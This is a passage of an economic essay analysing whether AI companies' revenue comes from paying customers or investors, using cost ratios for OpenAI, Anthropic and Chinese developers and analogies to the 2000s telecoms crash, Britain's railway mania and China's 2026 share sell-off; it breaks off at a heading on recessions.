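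Zitron is probably right that the cloud companies' AI revenue is highly concentrated. When a business pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays Google 50 cents for computing, the two companies report $1.50 in revenue, but the user spent only $1, so adding up revenue along the chain overstates demand. Concentration alone doesn't show that investors are paying, however. If Anthropic's customers cover its cloud bill, the cloud revenue comes from users, even though it arrives through one large buyer.

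### How a circular deal works

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys from the supplier. Google and Anthropic have such an arrangement:

1. Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $30 billion more.
2. Anthropic commits to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.
3. Google provides the machines, and Anthropic uses them to build models and serve customers.
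4. Anthropic pays the bills from cash that includes Google's investment, other investors' money and customers' payments.
5. Google records the payments as cloud revenue and keeps its stake in Anthropic.

Nothing in these steps is improper. Google spends money on chips and electricity, and its investment may turn out well. But if Anthropic had no customers, Google could still report up to $40 billion of cloud revenue that came entirely from its own investment. Someone looking only at Google's sales couldn't distinguish this revenue from revenue that came from outside demand.

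Even if Anthropic returned Google's full $40 billion investment through this deal, that would cover only about a third of the $121.3 billion commitment. Customers or other investors must supply the rest.

Anthropic had also spent little of its investors' money by the middle of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion. Tully puts its cash lower, at $122 billion, which would mean it had used up $19 billion. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

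The case against OpenAI is stronger. Its payments to Microsoft in 2025 exceeded its entire revenue of $13.07 billion. Even if all that revenue had gone to Microsoft, at least $4.1 billion must have come from elsewhere. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years, so other investors must also have helped to pay.

Some of OpenAI's investors are also its customers. In 2025, SoftBank, one of its largest investors, paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together equal to 9 per cent of its revenue. Both companies may have wanted what they bought, but their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a customer with no stake in OpenAI's success.

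### Revenue against cost at each developer

Whether investors pay for AI use depends partly on which costs count toward that use. For each dollar of revenue, the table compares the costs of serving users, all computing costs, and all operating expenses, including staff and marketing.

| Developer and period | Serving | All computing | All operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $0.57 | $1.25 | $2.60 |
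| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | not published | not published | $2.09, before stock pay |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.60 | $1.51 | $2.16 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.15–0.18 | $0.55 | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | not published | $0.58 | $1.03 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $0.72 | $3.40 | $5.92 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $0.33 | $7.11 | $11.56 |

All four developers earned more than they spent on serving users. Only Anthropic also earned enough to cover the computing for its next models, and only since the start of 2026. On these figures, investors have mostly been paying to build models rather than to run them.

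#### Anthropic

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Parekh reports that this had fallen to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, because revenue had grown 1,368 per cent in a year while computing costs had grown 300 per cent. The company made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters its original prospectus covered. Those results became public in October, two months after Zitron described both developers as unable to survive without investors.

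Serving users took less than a third of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. The cost per dollar of revenue was therefore less than

($8.945 billion ÷ 3) ÷ $16.286 billion = $0.18

Kahn gives a cost of $2.4 billion for the tokens Anthropic served to customers, which works out at 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. He says this cost had risen 135 per cent in a year, so a year earlier it must have been about $1 billion, or 88 cents for each dollar of revenue. Over that year, Anthropic's revenue went from barely covering its serving costs to covering them more than five times over.

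The 15 to 18 cents leave out the cost of developing Claude, and without that development customers would soon move to a rival's better model. They also leave out staff, marketing and any free use that Anthropic counts as marketing. The figure is an average, so some products could still be losing money.

It also depends on favourable rental contracts. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to the $5 billion of expensive short-term computing it bought that quarter. The loss also included a non-cash expense of $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Still, the cost of serving would have to rise more than fivefold before it exceeded revenue from customers.

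#### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

The 57-cent figure for OpenAI is an estimate. The company paid Microsoft $6.047 billion in 2025 for computing and other direct costs of serving customers. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's spending on these costs, which implies a total of about $7.5 billion.

This total probably includes most of the cost of free users. OpenAI paid Microsoft another $10.59 billion for research, which leaves less than $0.6 billion of its payments to Microsoft for marketing and administration. Unless OpenAI counted free answers as research or ran them mainly on other suppliers' machines, paying customers covered the cost of their own use and that of free users. The research payments also suggest that serving users took closer to a third of OpenAI's computing in 2025 than to the half that press reports implied.

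OpenAI is still making large losses overall. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, but its costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The adjusted figures also exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it raises the cost per dollar of revenue from $2.09 to $2.35.

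Anthropic counts a larger share of its sales through cloud partners as revenue than OpenAI does, which makes its costs per dollar of revenue look lower. But the difference in accounting can't explain a gap of more than a dollar in total costs per dollar of revenue.

MiniMax and Z.ai relied far more on investors. By Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was three times the cost of the computing its customers used, but only about a seventh of the cost of its research computing.

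### What flat-rate plans hid

A company average can hide customers who use far more than they pay for, especially on flat-rate plans. Makers of programming tools offered the most generous of these plans and later had to explain publicly why they were ending them.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used to charge Copilot subscribers by the request. A quick question could count the same against a subscriber's allowance as an agent's coding session that lasted hours. When GitHub announced in April 2026 that it would charge by use, it acknowledged that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors the same month that all the company's products with a price per user would also start charging for use.

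The gap could be large under Cursor's earlier pricing. A customer would have paid about 4 cents, the price of one request, for an agent session that sent 350,000 tokens to Claude Sonnet 4. That session cost about $1.35 at Anthropic's published prices.

This gap equals the loss only for a company that buys tokens at published prices, as Cursor did. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses tokens with a published price of $2,000. A company that bought those tokens from Anthropic would lose $1,800. If Anthropic sold the subscription itself, it would lose $160 if it spent 18 cents to serve each dollar's worth of tokens, or $1,560 at the 88 cents it spent in early 2025. When subscribers were reported in 2025 to be using thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan, the subsidy was therefore much larger than it would be for the same use now.

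#### What customers did when prices rose

In June 2025 Cursor replaced its main plan with $20 of credit, which customers spent at roughly the published price of tokens. Some customers' bills rose sharply, and the chief executive apologised and offered refunds. Cursor then lost ground to Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers disliked paying the published price, but many could avoid it by switching to a rival that still offered a more generous plan, so their departure is weak evidence that they would have stopped using AI without that option.

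By the spring of 2026, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had all given up unlimited flat-rate plans and tied customers' allowances more closely to the tokens they used, which made it harder for customers to avoid the cost of their use. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic still grew 48 per cent in the third quarter. Revenue from programmers should have stalled if investors' money had been the main reason for the tools' popularity, so this growth is some of the best evidence that many customers will pay much more of the cost themselves.

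This evidence isn't conclusive, because some use is still subsidized. Plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month still include usage that may cost more to provide than the subscriber pays. OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively to win business customers, and its investors, who cover about half its total costs, indirectly help pay for those cuts.

### Customers can leave, but the bills remain

Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so their decision to stay is good evidence that they value Claude at today's price. A customer under a five-year contract might keep paying for software that nobody used. However, Anthropic's revenue is also less secure because these customers can leave so easily.

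Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its costs. It must pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 under its existing commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace. To keep spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year. Its cash could cover a shortfall for a year or two, but investors would then be paying for computing that customers were expected to pay for.

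Anthropic could also lose some revenue by enforcing its rules more strictly, even if the customers affected were willing to keep paying. The company estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. The more customers accept, the more of its computing bill Anthropic can cover with promised revenue. But customers who expect prices to keep falling have good reason to refuse.

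## What happened to use in earlier crashes and in China's 2026 sell-off

Nobody has yet seen what AI customers do when investors stop funding the industry for years. Telecoms companies and railways have both been through something similar, and use of their networks kept growing while the shareholders who had paid for them lost heavily. The collapse in Chinese AI shares since June 2026 is a more direct test, but most of the figures that could show whether AI use kept growing end soon after the fall began.

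### The telecoms crash

The Nasdaq index, which included many internet and telecoms companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Construction shrank too. American spending on telecoms equipment grew 17 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell 24 per cent in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002).

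The research firm TeleGeography estimated that the price of sending data between major cities had also fallen, by about 70 per cent a year for three years, or 97 per cent in total (Mark, 2002, *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*). A fast line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 by early 2002.

Traffic kept growing throughout. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated how much data crossed the American internet's backbones, its main long-distance lines:

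| December | Terabytes in the month |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1995 | no estimate |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 |

By the end of 2002, internet traffic was at least eight times as high as in December 1999, the last December before the crash. These are rough estimates, and the latest was made in the first days of the month it covers. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) cites official data showing that data traffic grew only 48 per cent in the year to June 2001. That figure may include companies' private data lines, which grew more slowly than the internet. Even if it doesn't, 48 per cent is fast growth for an industry in collapse.

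Traffic growth did not rescue the carriers. If a carrier's traffic doubles in a year while its price per unit falls 70 per cent, its income falls by 40 per cent (2 × 0.3 = 0.6). Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* described the result in 2002: "The Internet is growing vigorously, but spending isn't".

The amount of unused fibre is less certain. In June 2001 Deseret News reported that 95 per cent of it was idle. Hardy describes how the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers had "lit" 35 per cent, meaning they had connected it to equipment that could send signals through it, which would leave 65 per cent dark. Some dark fibre is normal. Digging a trench costs far more than the glass, so carriers lay plenty of spare strands while the trench is open. According to OFS Fitel, a fibre manufacturer, carriers had historically lit between 30 and 60 per cent.

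Merrill Lynch also estimated that traffic filled an average of 10.7 per cent of active capacity in 2002, compared with a historical average of 15 per cent. Low averages are normal because carriers build for peak traffic. OFS Fitel assumed that peaks were ten times the average and would therefore need 107 per cent of capacity, so it predicted a shortage by the following winter. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, or 54 to 64 per cent of capacity. No general shortage came. OFS Fitel, like Nvidia today, sold products that customers would want if they expected a shortage.

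### How a false growth rate fed the boom

Investors had paid for this capacity partly because they believed internet traffic doubled every 100 days. A US Commerce Department paper repeated that claim in April 1998 and attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. At that rate, traffic would have grown 12.5-fold a year, but it was only about doubling each year.

The claim had once been roughly true. Odlyzko's estimates imply that traffic doubled about every 112 days between 1994 and 1996. Growth then slowed, but people in the industry kept quoting the old rate. In May 2000 UUNET's chief scientist was still describing tenfold annual growth, although his own slides showed sevenfold growth, and that was in the size of UUNET's network, not the traffic on it.

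Investors also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only a tenth of that network's capacity. The last column of the table projects Odlyzko's growth rates forward four years:

| Traffic | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
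| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore rose about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's figure for actual growth to the end of 2001. Over the same period, carriers increased fibre mileage fivefold and better optical equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even that capacity would not have been enough.

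The false figure affected investment. In an account published by the Richmond Fed, the head of a North Carolina telecoms association recalled that capital was easy to raise while officials talked of the internet doubling every 90 days. Traffic actually grew about 100 per cent a year, which was not enough for all the new carriers. They cut prices to win customers, their margins and share prices fell, and capital became hard to raise.

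Forecasters of AI demand could repeat both mistakes. They could keep using growth rates from before companies began to economise in 2026. They could also apply Google's 6.7-fold growth in tokens to all AI computing, even though Microsoft's service for business developers was growing less than half as fast.

### Britain's railway mania

British railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to *Railway Mania*, a website on the episode. A leading share index stood at 167.9 in mid-1845, then lost 64 per cent of its value and ended 1849 at 60.5. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the mileage in service and the revenue per mile for each year. Multiplying them gives a rough total for what passengers and freight customers paid:

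| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3m |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8m |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £10.4m |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3m |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £13.1m |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6m |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8m |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3m |

Customers spent about three-quarters more on railways in 1851 than in 1845, when railway shares peaked. Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, because it can fall when railways cut fares even if more people travel. Revenue dipped by about 4 per cent in 1849, near the bottom of the crash and after several years of turmoil in the wider economy, so use may have stalled that year.

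Railway mileage grew fastest after share prices had started to fall. Parliament had already authorised the lines, and investors had bought many of the shares in instalments, so money kept coming in for projects that looked much worse than when they began. The contracts that AI companies have signed for data centres opening in 2028 and 2029 could have a similar effect.

Building did eventually stop. Companies never built about a third of the 9,500 miles of railway that Parliament authorised in 1846, according to *Railway Mania (1840s Britain)*. Towns on those routes lost no existing service, but railway use ended up lower than it would have been if the money had lasted. Some of the unbuilt lines might have been a waste, however, since many lines that did open earned very little.

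Promoters had told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a year, or 10 per cent of the cost, before running expenses. Construction actually cost 50 to 100 per cent more, and new lines earned roughly £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or 2.5 to 5 per cent of that higher cost. Odlyzko argues that this headlong expansion caused the disaster, and that accounting fraud only hid it for a while. Even well-run railways suffered, because they had built or bought unprofitable branches. Yet Odlyzko concludes elsewhere that the mania left Britain with a "nationwide communication network of great utility".

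#### The newspapers that closed

Most of Britain's railway press did disappear when the mania's funding ended. In the autumn of 1845 the country had more than two dozen newspapers and magazines devoted to railways, including two dailies. They lived largely on advertising from the promoters of new lines, who paid for it with investors' money. When that advertising dried up at the end of the year, most of the papers closed at once. Only a few were left by the middle of 1846, and some of those were short of cash.

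Some readers presumably still wanted railway news, but their payments had never covered the cost of so many papers. The established railway lines could cover their running costs from fares and freight charges even when their shareholders were losing money. The crash therefore closed most of the papers within months, while trains kept running and new stations opened.

### China's 2026 sell-off

The STAR 50 index tracks 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology market, many of them chip makers. It rose about 75 per cent between April and June 2026, and at its peak on 30 June it traded at more than 80 times expected earnings, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). By late October it had fallen about 40 per cent, wiping out roughly $480 billion, as The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reports. The fall erased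 nearly all of the spring's gains, leaving the index about 5 per cent above where it started.

#### Why the shares fell

No single event set off the selling. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the risk that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. The Straits Times also mentions worries about AI demand and China's export curbs. High prices are the best-supported explanation, because even after the fall the index stood at about 100 times past earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. There is no sign that Chinese use fell first, since the national token count had passed 500 trillion a day in June.

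Some of the worst losses had little to do with how much Chinese customers use AI. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which sell optical parts to American data centres, fell about 60 per cent, partly because the US government was moving towards a ban. Shares in Unitree, a robot maker, halved after it listed in August.

The market has not recovered. The STAR 50 stood at 1,788.85 on 17 August, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026) puts it at 1,221.79 by midday on 27 November, even after a 4.4 per cent rise that morning. That afternoon its gain for the day passed 12 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Chine : l'indice composite STAR bondit de 12%* (2026). The government had promised new support, and the premier had called on state-backed investors to do more to steady the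 market. RYT9's *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นจีน* reports that the effect faded within a week and that Innolight fell another 9 per cent on 4 December.

#### Tokens, prices and cloud revenue

The national token count ends too early to show how the sell-off affected use. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts the daily count above 500 trillion in June. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports a Tencent executive's statement that it was still above that level in July. An official report published in November, described in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026), still used March's figure of 140 trillion.

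A more recent weekly count of tokens processed by Chinese models reached 165.94 trillion in the week of 23–29 November, up 49 per cent from the week before, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). That was the 31st week in a row in which Chinese models had led American ones. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) counted 13 such weeks on the OpenRouter marketplace by 26 July, exactly 18 weeks earlier, so both reports almost certainly use OpenRouter's data.

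In late May, OpenRouter processed just over 31 trillion tokens a week across all models. Chinese models alone now process more than five times that on the platform, so the crash in Chinese shares didn't stop their growth there. But OpenRouter's customers are software developers around the world, many with no connection to Chinese investors. The token count can also jump by half in a week, so it is a poor measure of the trend.

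Wang and Ma (2026) report in *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and DeepSeek offered discounts of up to 50 per cent on selected products during November's Double 11 shopping festival. These discounts are weak evidence of the crash's effect on prices, because Chinese developers were already in a price war before it. Costs are rising for some users. Xinhua reported on 5 December that AI services were rapidly moving from free trials to charging by use.

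Cloud revenue is the best evidence from inside China. Alibaba earned 17.9 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) from AI-related products between July and September, the first three months of the sell-off. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that this revenue had at least doubled from a year earlier for the 13th quarter in a row. Cloud sales to outside customers rose 64 per cent.

But comparisons with the previous year can hide a recent slowdown. If Alibaba's AI revenue had already reached this level by June and then stopped growing, it would still have doubled over the year. One figure does show growth since the previous quarter. The number of businesses paying for Accio, Alibaba's AI tool for online merchants, doubled to 100,000. This is encouraging, but it covers only one product.

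It is also unclear whether AI companies have less money to spend. Foreign investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan through Hong Kong's trading link in the third quarter, and one investment manager expects the crash to stop many companies from listing. Yet Alibaba was already spending more cash than it brought in, and its capital spending still rose 60 per cent over the year, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Many local governments offer small businesses vouchers and loans to buy tokens, so if Chinese use holds up, public money may be part of the reason.

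So far, share prices in China have fallen severely without a measured fall in AI use. It is too early to say more, because the available figures cover only one to five months of the sell-off, and none covers a period after AI companies have run out of money.

### The American fall of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 10.3 per cent and the broader Nasdaq fell 4.2 per cent. According to Axios, it was the chip index's worst day in more than six years and the Nasdaq's worst in more than a year.

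The fall had no obvious effect on AI use. Token volume on Vercel's gateway grew faster in June and July than in May, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by almost half in the third quarter. But investors soon regained confidence. The Nasdaq reached a new record in early October, and Anthropic's share sale followed in November. The fall was too brief to count as a correction, so it can't show how users would respond to one.

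### Where the analogies fail

A new fibre cable is designed to last 25 or 30 years, although carriers may choose to replace it sooner. If it lies unused for five years after a crash, most of its working life remains. A chip that lasts five years would be worthless after the same wait, so owners can't hold surplus chips for years until demand catches up, as they did with fibre and railway track. Chips also cost more to run than fibre. Data-centre buildings and power connections are more like fibre, because later generations of chips can use them.

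AI chips are more comparable to the optical equipment and routers at the ends of the cables than to the fibre itself. Odlyzko found a smaller glut in this equipment than in fibre, and thought that rapid obsolescence made the glut less of a problem. A glut of AI chips might therefore also clear within a few years, but it would leave less capacity for later users to buy cheaply.

Capacity also outgrew demand by much more in fibre than in AI. Potential fibre capacity grew more than 100 times as much as demand in four years. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while even on sceptical estimates token demand grew two- to threefold. Chip rents were also several times the full cost in November, whereas by 2002 bandwidth was selling at or below cost. The AI industry may still end up with too many chips, but it hadn't by late 2026.

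Backbone lines were also a small part of what internet users paid for. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all American backbone traffic cost about $2 billion a year, while non-household customers spent about $15 billion on internet connections. For a household with broadband, the backbone cost about $3 a month. If the surviving carriers had doubled their prices after the crash, most users would hardly have noticed. Computing is a much larger part of the cost of AI. Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on it, so a change in the price of computing would affect its customers far more.

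Like railway passengers, internet users in 2001 mostly paid for their own use. Many AI customers do too, such as an insurer that pays for Claude out of its premiums. But about 900 million people use ChatGPT without paying, and some start-ups resell tokens for less than they cost. These users and start-ups are more like the readers of railway newspapers in 1845, because investors are paying part of the bill.

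## How a financial correction would reach users

The Nasdaq fell 10 per cent in the week to 20 November 2026, its worst week since March 2020. Its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) attributes the fall to higher interest rates, a newly elected Congress that wants to slow data-centre construction, and turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned. Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026) reports that shares in AI infrastructure companies were still falling on 25 November, although Anthropic's rose.

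It is too soon to see any effect on use. A lower share price affects users only if it leads somebody to spend less. Croucher therefore worries less about a valuation problem than about a credit problem, in which lenders stop lending.

Even the hyperscalers now borrow. Most spent more cash this year than their businesses brought in, according to ECB findings that Croucher cites. They need the loans to build, but could run their existing machines without them. In one recent quarter, Meta's operations generated $31.86 billion and its capital expenditure was $31.08 billion, theCUBE Research reports. If lenders turned Meta away, it could stop building and have over $10 billion a month to spare.

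Neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, have no such cushion. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that lenders now test only whether a borrower has income that doesn't depend on the price of computing. He quotes Elon Musk's claim that debt markets have "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without such income. Musk may be exaggerating, because his company SpaceX has such income and competes with the neoclouds.

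### Users who don't pay the full cost

ChatGPT's free version would be an obvious place for OpenAI to save money. The company could keep it open but give each person fewer answers, or answers from a smaller model. Epoch AI expects a similar change if computing power runs short, with everyday users moving to cheaper models while the largest models are used for work such as programming.

ChatGPT's advertising brings in about $1.10 a year for each free user, which could nearly cover the cost of running a very cheap model. Matsuoka reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost at most $0.18 per million tokens in May. At that price, an ordinary request of 9,000 tokens costs about 0.16 cents, so $1.10 would buy almost two requests a day for a year. DeepSeek may have been selling below cost, but free chat could survive a funding crash at lower quality.

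Start-ups that resell tokens at a loss would have to adjust too. Without investors, Cursor would have had to buy 23 per cent fewer tokens from Anthropic in early 2026, or raise its prices by 30 per cent without losing customers, until its own cheaper model was ready. A start-up with no customers would stop buying tokens. If other start-ups closed, many of their customers could switch to a rival or buy directly from the model developer.

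### When a supplier fails

Some neoclouds will probably fail. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about neoclouds' debts. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) cites a forecast that more than 80 per cent of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent, even though demand for their chips is strong.

If a cloud company failed, its chips would still be usable. An expert Kulp interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (2026) expects a failing company's machines to be sold at a new price. Feeley thinks the buyers will be financially strong companies with their own power supply, and that sites with working electricity connections will hold their value better than the chips. Customers could still lose service for days or weeks while lenders and courts decided who was in charge, and a small company with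 all its work on one cloud would suffer most.

A model developer's failure would be more disruptive, because only the developer and its cloud partners can run a model whose parameters are secret. But a buyer of the failed company would have a strong reason to keep the service open. Serving customers costs Anthropic at most 18 cents for each dollar of revenue, so a new owner that stopped all research could keep most of the rest until customers left for better models.

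Open-weight models could remain available even if their makers failed and nobody rescued them, because anyone with a copy of the published parameters and enough chips can run one. Matsuoka estimates that Chinese open-weight models account for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, and that hyperscalers earn operating margins above 33 per cent from selling the output of such models. The hyperscalers would therefore have good reason to keep offering them. But a model whose maker had failed would gradually fall behind unless someone else improved it.

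Matsuoka says customers can move between models in days. That is realistic for simple requests, but a company that has spent months adapting an agent to one model would need longer to test a replacement.

### Why the machines would keep running

The owner of a chip has already spent the purchase price, so it makes sense to run the chip whenever customers pay more than the cost of running it. Matsuoka calculates the cost per petabyte of data fetched from memory like this:

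cost per petabyte = (purchase + electricity + upkeep, per hour) ÷ petabytes per hour

The table applies this formula to an H100 that its owner has paid off and to a Blackwell chip bought in 2026. The purchase price, spread over four years, includes a share of the cost of the building and equipment around the chip.

| | Old H100 | New Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, per hour | none left | $2.35 |
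| Electricity, per hour | $0.07 | $0.15 |
| Staff and upkeep, per hour | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Petabytes fetched per hour | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| Full cost per petabyte | – | $0.174 |
| Running cost per petabyte | $0.054 | $0.025 |

The gap between the old chip's $0.054 and the new chip's $0.174 matters to someone deciding whether to buy. For someone who already owns both, the new chip costs less than half as much to run per petabyte, so in a crash owners would switch off their oldest chips first.

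Rental prices would have to fall a very long way before owners switched off working machines. In late November a new Blackwell chip rented for about 69 cents per petabyte. After a 75 per cent fall, buying another at 2026 prices would no longer pay. Owners would do better to switch off their H100s only after a 92 per cent fall, and their Blackwells only after a 96 per cent fall. If prices fell by between 75 and 92 per cent, construction could stop completely while every working machine stayed on.

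Suppose a neocloud bought Blackwells with borrowed money and the rent then drops to $2 an hour per chip. The full cost is $2.75, so the company can't repay its loans. But running a chip costs only 40 cents an hour, so a lender that takes over a fully rented chip can earn about $14,000 a year by keeping it running instead of switching it off.

These running costs are calculated for busy machines. Staff and upkeep cost nearly the same however busy a chip is, so a fall in demand raises the cost of each token. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how heavily users loaded them. Owners could limit the increase by moving the remaining work onto fewer machines. The running costs also leave out building rent, which a tenant must pay every month.

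Old chips also have less memory. A large open model such as GLM-5.2 needs about ten H100s but only three of the newest Blackwells, so old chips suit smaller models better.

Cheap resale would help users in the meantime. SemiAnalysis's measure of H100 rents fell about 57 per cent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to Feeley. Google's monthly token count rose from 9.7 trillion in May 2024 to 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025. Falling rents didn't cause all of that growth, but they didn't prevent it either, even though they hurt owners and lenders.

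Low prices would also lead owners to keep old chips longer. Where electricity is scarce, an owner can get more work from the same power by replacing an H100 with a more efficient chip, but Matsuoka calculates that this is profitable only if customers pay more than about 11 cents per petabyte.

### Moving chips from research to customers

A developer short of money has another source of capacity, which is its own research. Suppose it has 90,000 chips, with 30,000 serving users and 60,000 developing models, which is roughly Anthropic's split. Moving half of the development chips doubles the number serving users:

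1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3

The effect is smaller for a developer that already uses more of its computing for customers. If half of its chips serve users, moving half of the rest to the same work raises serving capacity by 50 per cent.

Moving chips from research to serving customers can make up for some cancelled construction, but it gives only a one-time boost. If customers' needs double every year, the developer uses up the extra capacity within a year and must then buy more chips or cut research further. The extra capacity also earns money only if customers are waiting for it. After a crash there might be none, and returning rented chips would save more money. Anthropic could do that quickly with the SpaceX machines it reportedly rents on 90-day terms, but it can't cancel most of its other commitments.

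OpenAI would have to cut research much further. In the third quarter it spent $20.9 billion, excluding pay in shares, against revenue of $10 billion. If serving users still costs 57 cents per dollar of revenue, as in 2025, its other costs were about $15.2 billion. If investors stopped funding it and revenue did not grow, OpenAI would have to cut those other costs by 72 per cent to break even. It has also reportedly cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $20 billion, according to Wilkins' *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (2026).

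### Cancelled data centres

Companies were already cancelling or reconsidering projects before the November sell-off. Microsoft pulled out of a British data centre planned with the neocloud Nscale, as Wheatley reported in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). Voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia, which has invested in its own customers and backed their loans, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such help.

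Cancelled projects don't take away any machines that people use now. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of computing power can grow for years even if spending on it stays level. The stock grew 2.6-fold last year, so chips added during the year make up 62 per cent of it. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing power each year, and that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70 per cent a year.

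| Spending on new chips | Computing power after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 2.4 times today's | 12 times |
| Stays level | 1.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Halves and stays there | 1.4 times | 2.6 times |
| Falls by 80% and stays there | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Stops | no change | no change |

The calculation leaves out installation delays and worn-out chips. Few chips would wear out within three years. At recent growth rates, about 85 per cent of the stock is less than two years old, and those chips would still be within a five-year working life three years from now.

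Better software would raise output further. If each token needs 30 per cent less computation every year, as Matsuoka assumes, existing machines could produce 2.9 times as many tokens after three years, so use could grow even if nobody bought another chip. But if spending halved, as in the table, the world would have less than a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and the shortage would affect heavy users such as programmers most.

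### A recession

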